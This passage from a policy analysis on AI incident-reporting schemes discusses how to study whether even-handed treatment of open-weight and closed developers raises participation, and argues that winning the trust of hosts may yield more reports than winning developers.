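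Such a study would be difficult because there are few frontier developers. Suppose researchers randomly assigned eight developers to two trial schemes, four to an even-handed one and four to a biased one. If all four joined the even-handed scheme and none joined the biased one, the result would be fairly convincing, since that would happen by chance only once in 70 times. But if three joined the even-handed scheme and one joined the biased one, a split at least that large would happen by chance 24% of the time. The developers would also not be independent cases, because each decision would depend on who else had joined, as the invented example shows.

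A survey experiment would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could describe schemes to safety and legal staff at developers, hosts and companies that use AI, randomly including or omitting each of four features: even-handed rules, a safe harbour, a legal duty and useful feedback. If 200 people each judged four of the 16 possible schemes, there would be 800 answers, about 400 with each feature and 400 without it. Researchers could then compare, for example, how much even-handed rules mattered to open-weight and closed developers. The answers would show only what people say they would do, and some might claim to care about fairness when their company mainly feared a lawsuit.

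Researchers could check this by comparing the same companies' reports before and after a real change, such as a government introducing a safe harbour in some places before others, or an operator first publishing figures on how it treats each kind of model. Schemes would have to start collecting data on non-members now, because nobody can reconstruct later why a company declined to join.

### When a fair scheme receives few reports

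A scheme can treat everyone impartially and still receive few reports. AIS was free, was open to companies of every kind and protected their identities, yet it lost most of its members. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone but gets few from industry. In the two-firm model, sharing collapses even though the rules treat both firms alike.

For open-weight models, it also matters whose trust the scheme wins. In the earlier invented example, an open-weight model causes 100 harmful events a year, of which the developer detects 10 and the hosts detect 30. Suppose that the developer and the hosts mistrust the scheme and report only 40% of what they detect, and that even-handed treatment would raise this to 80%.

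| Who gains confidence in the scheme | Reports before | Reports after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| The hosts | 12 | 24 | 12 |

Persuading the hosts to participate produces three times as many extra reports as persuading the developer. A scheme focused on fairness to the companies that train models could neglect the companies that hold most of the information. Hosts have their own worries, such as losing customers who value privacy or being the only company anyone can blame for a stranger's misuse, and treating open-weight and closed developers equally would address neither of these.

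The objection is weaker as an argument that fairness is not worth the trouble. If all groups under-report to a similar extent, the operator can partly correct for the low numbers. But if developers of either open-weight or closed models stay away because they expect worse treatment, the operator cannot tell whether their models are safe or their incidents are going unreported. A modest number of reports from both sides may therefore be more useful than a larger number from one, particularly for faults that open-weight and closed models share.
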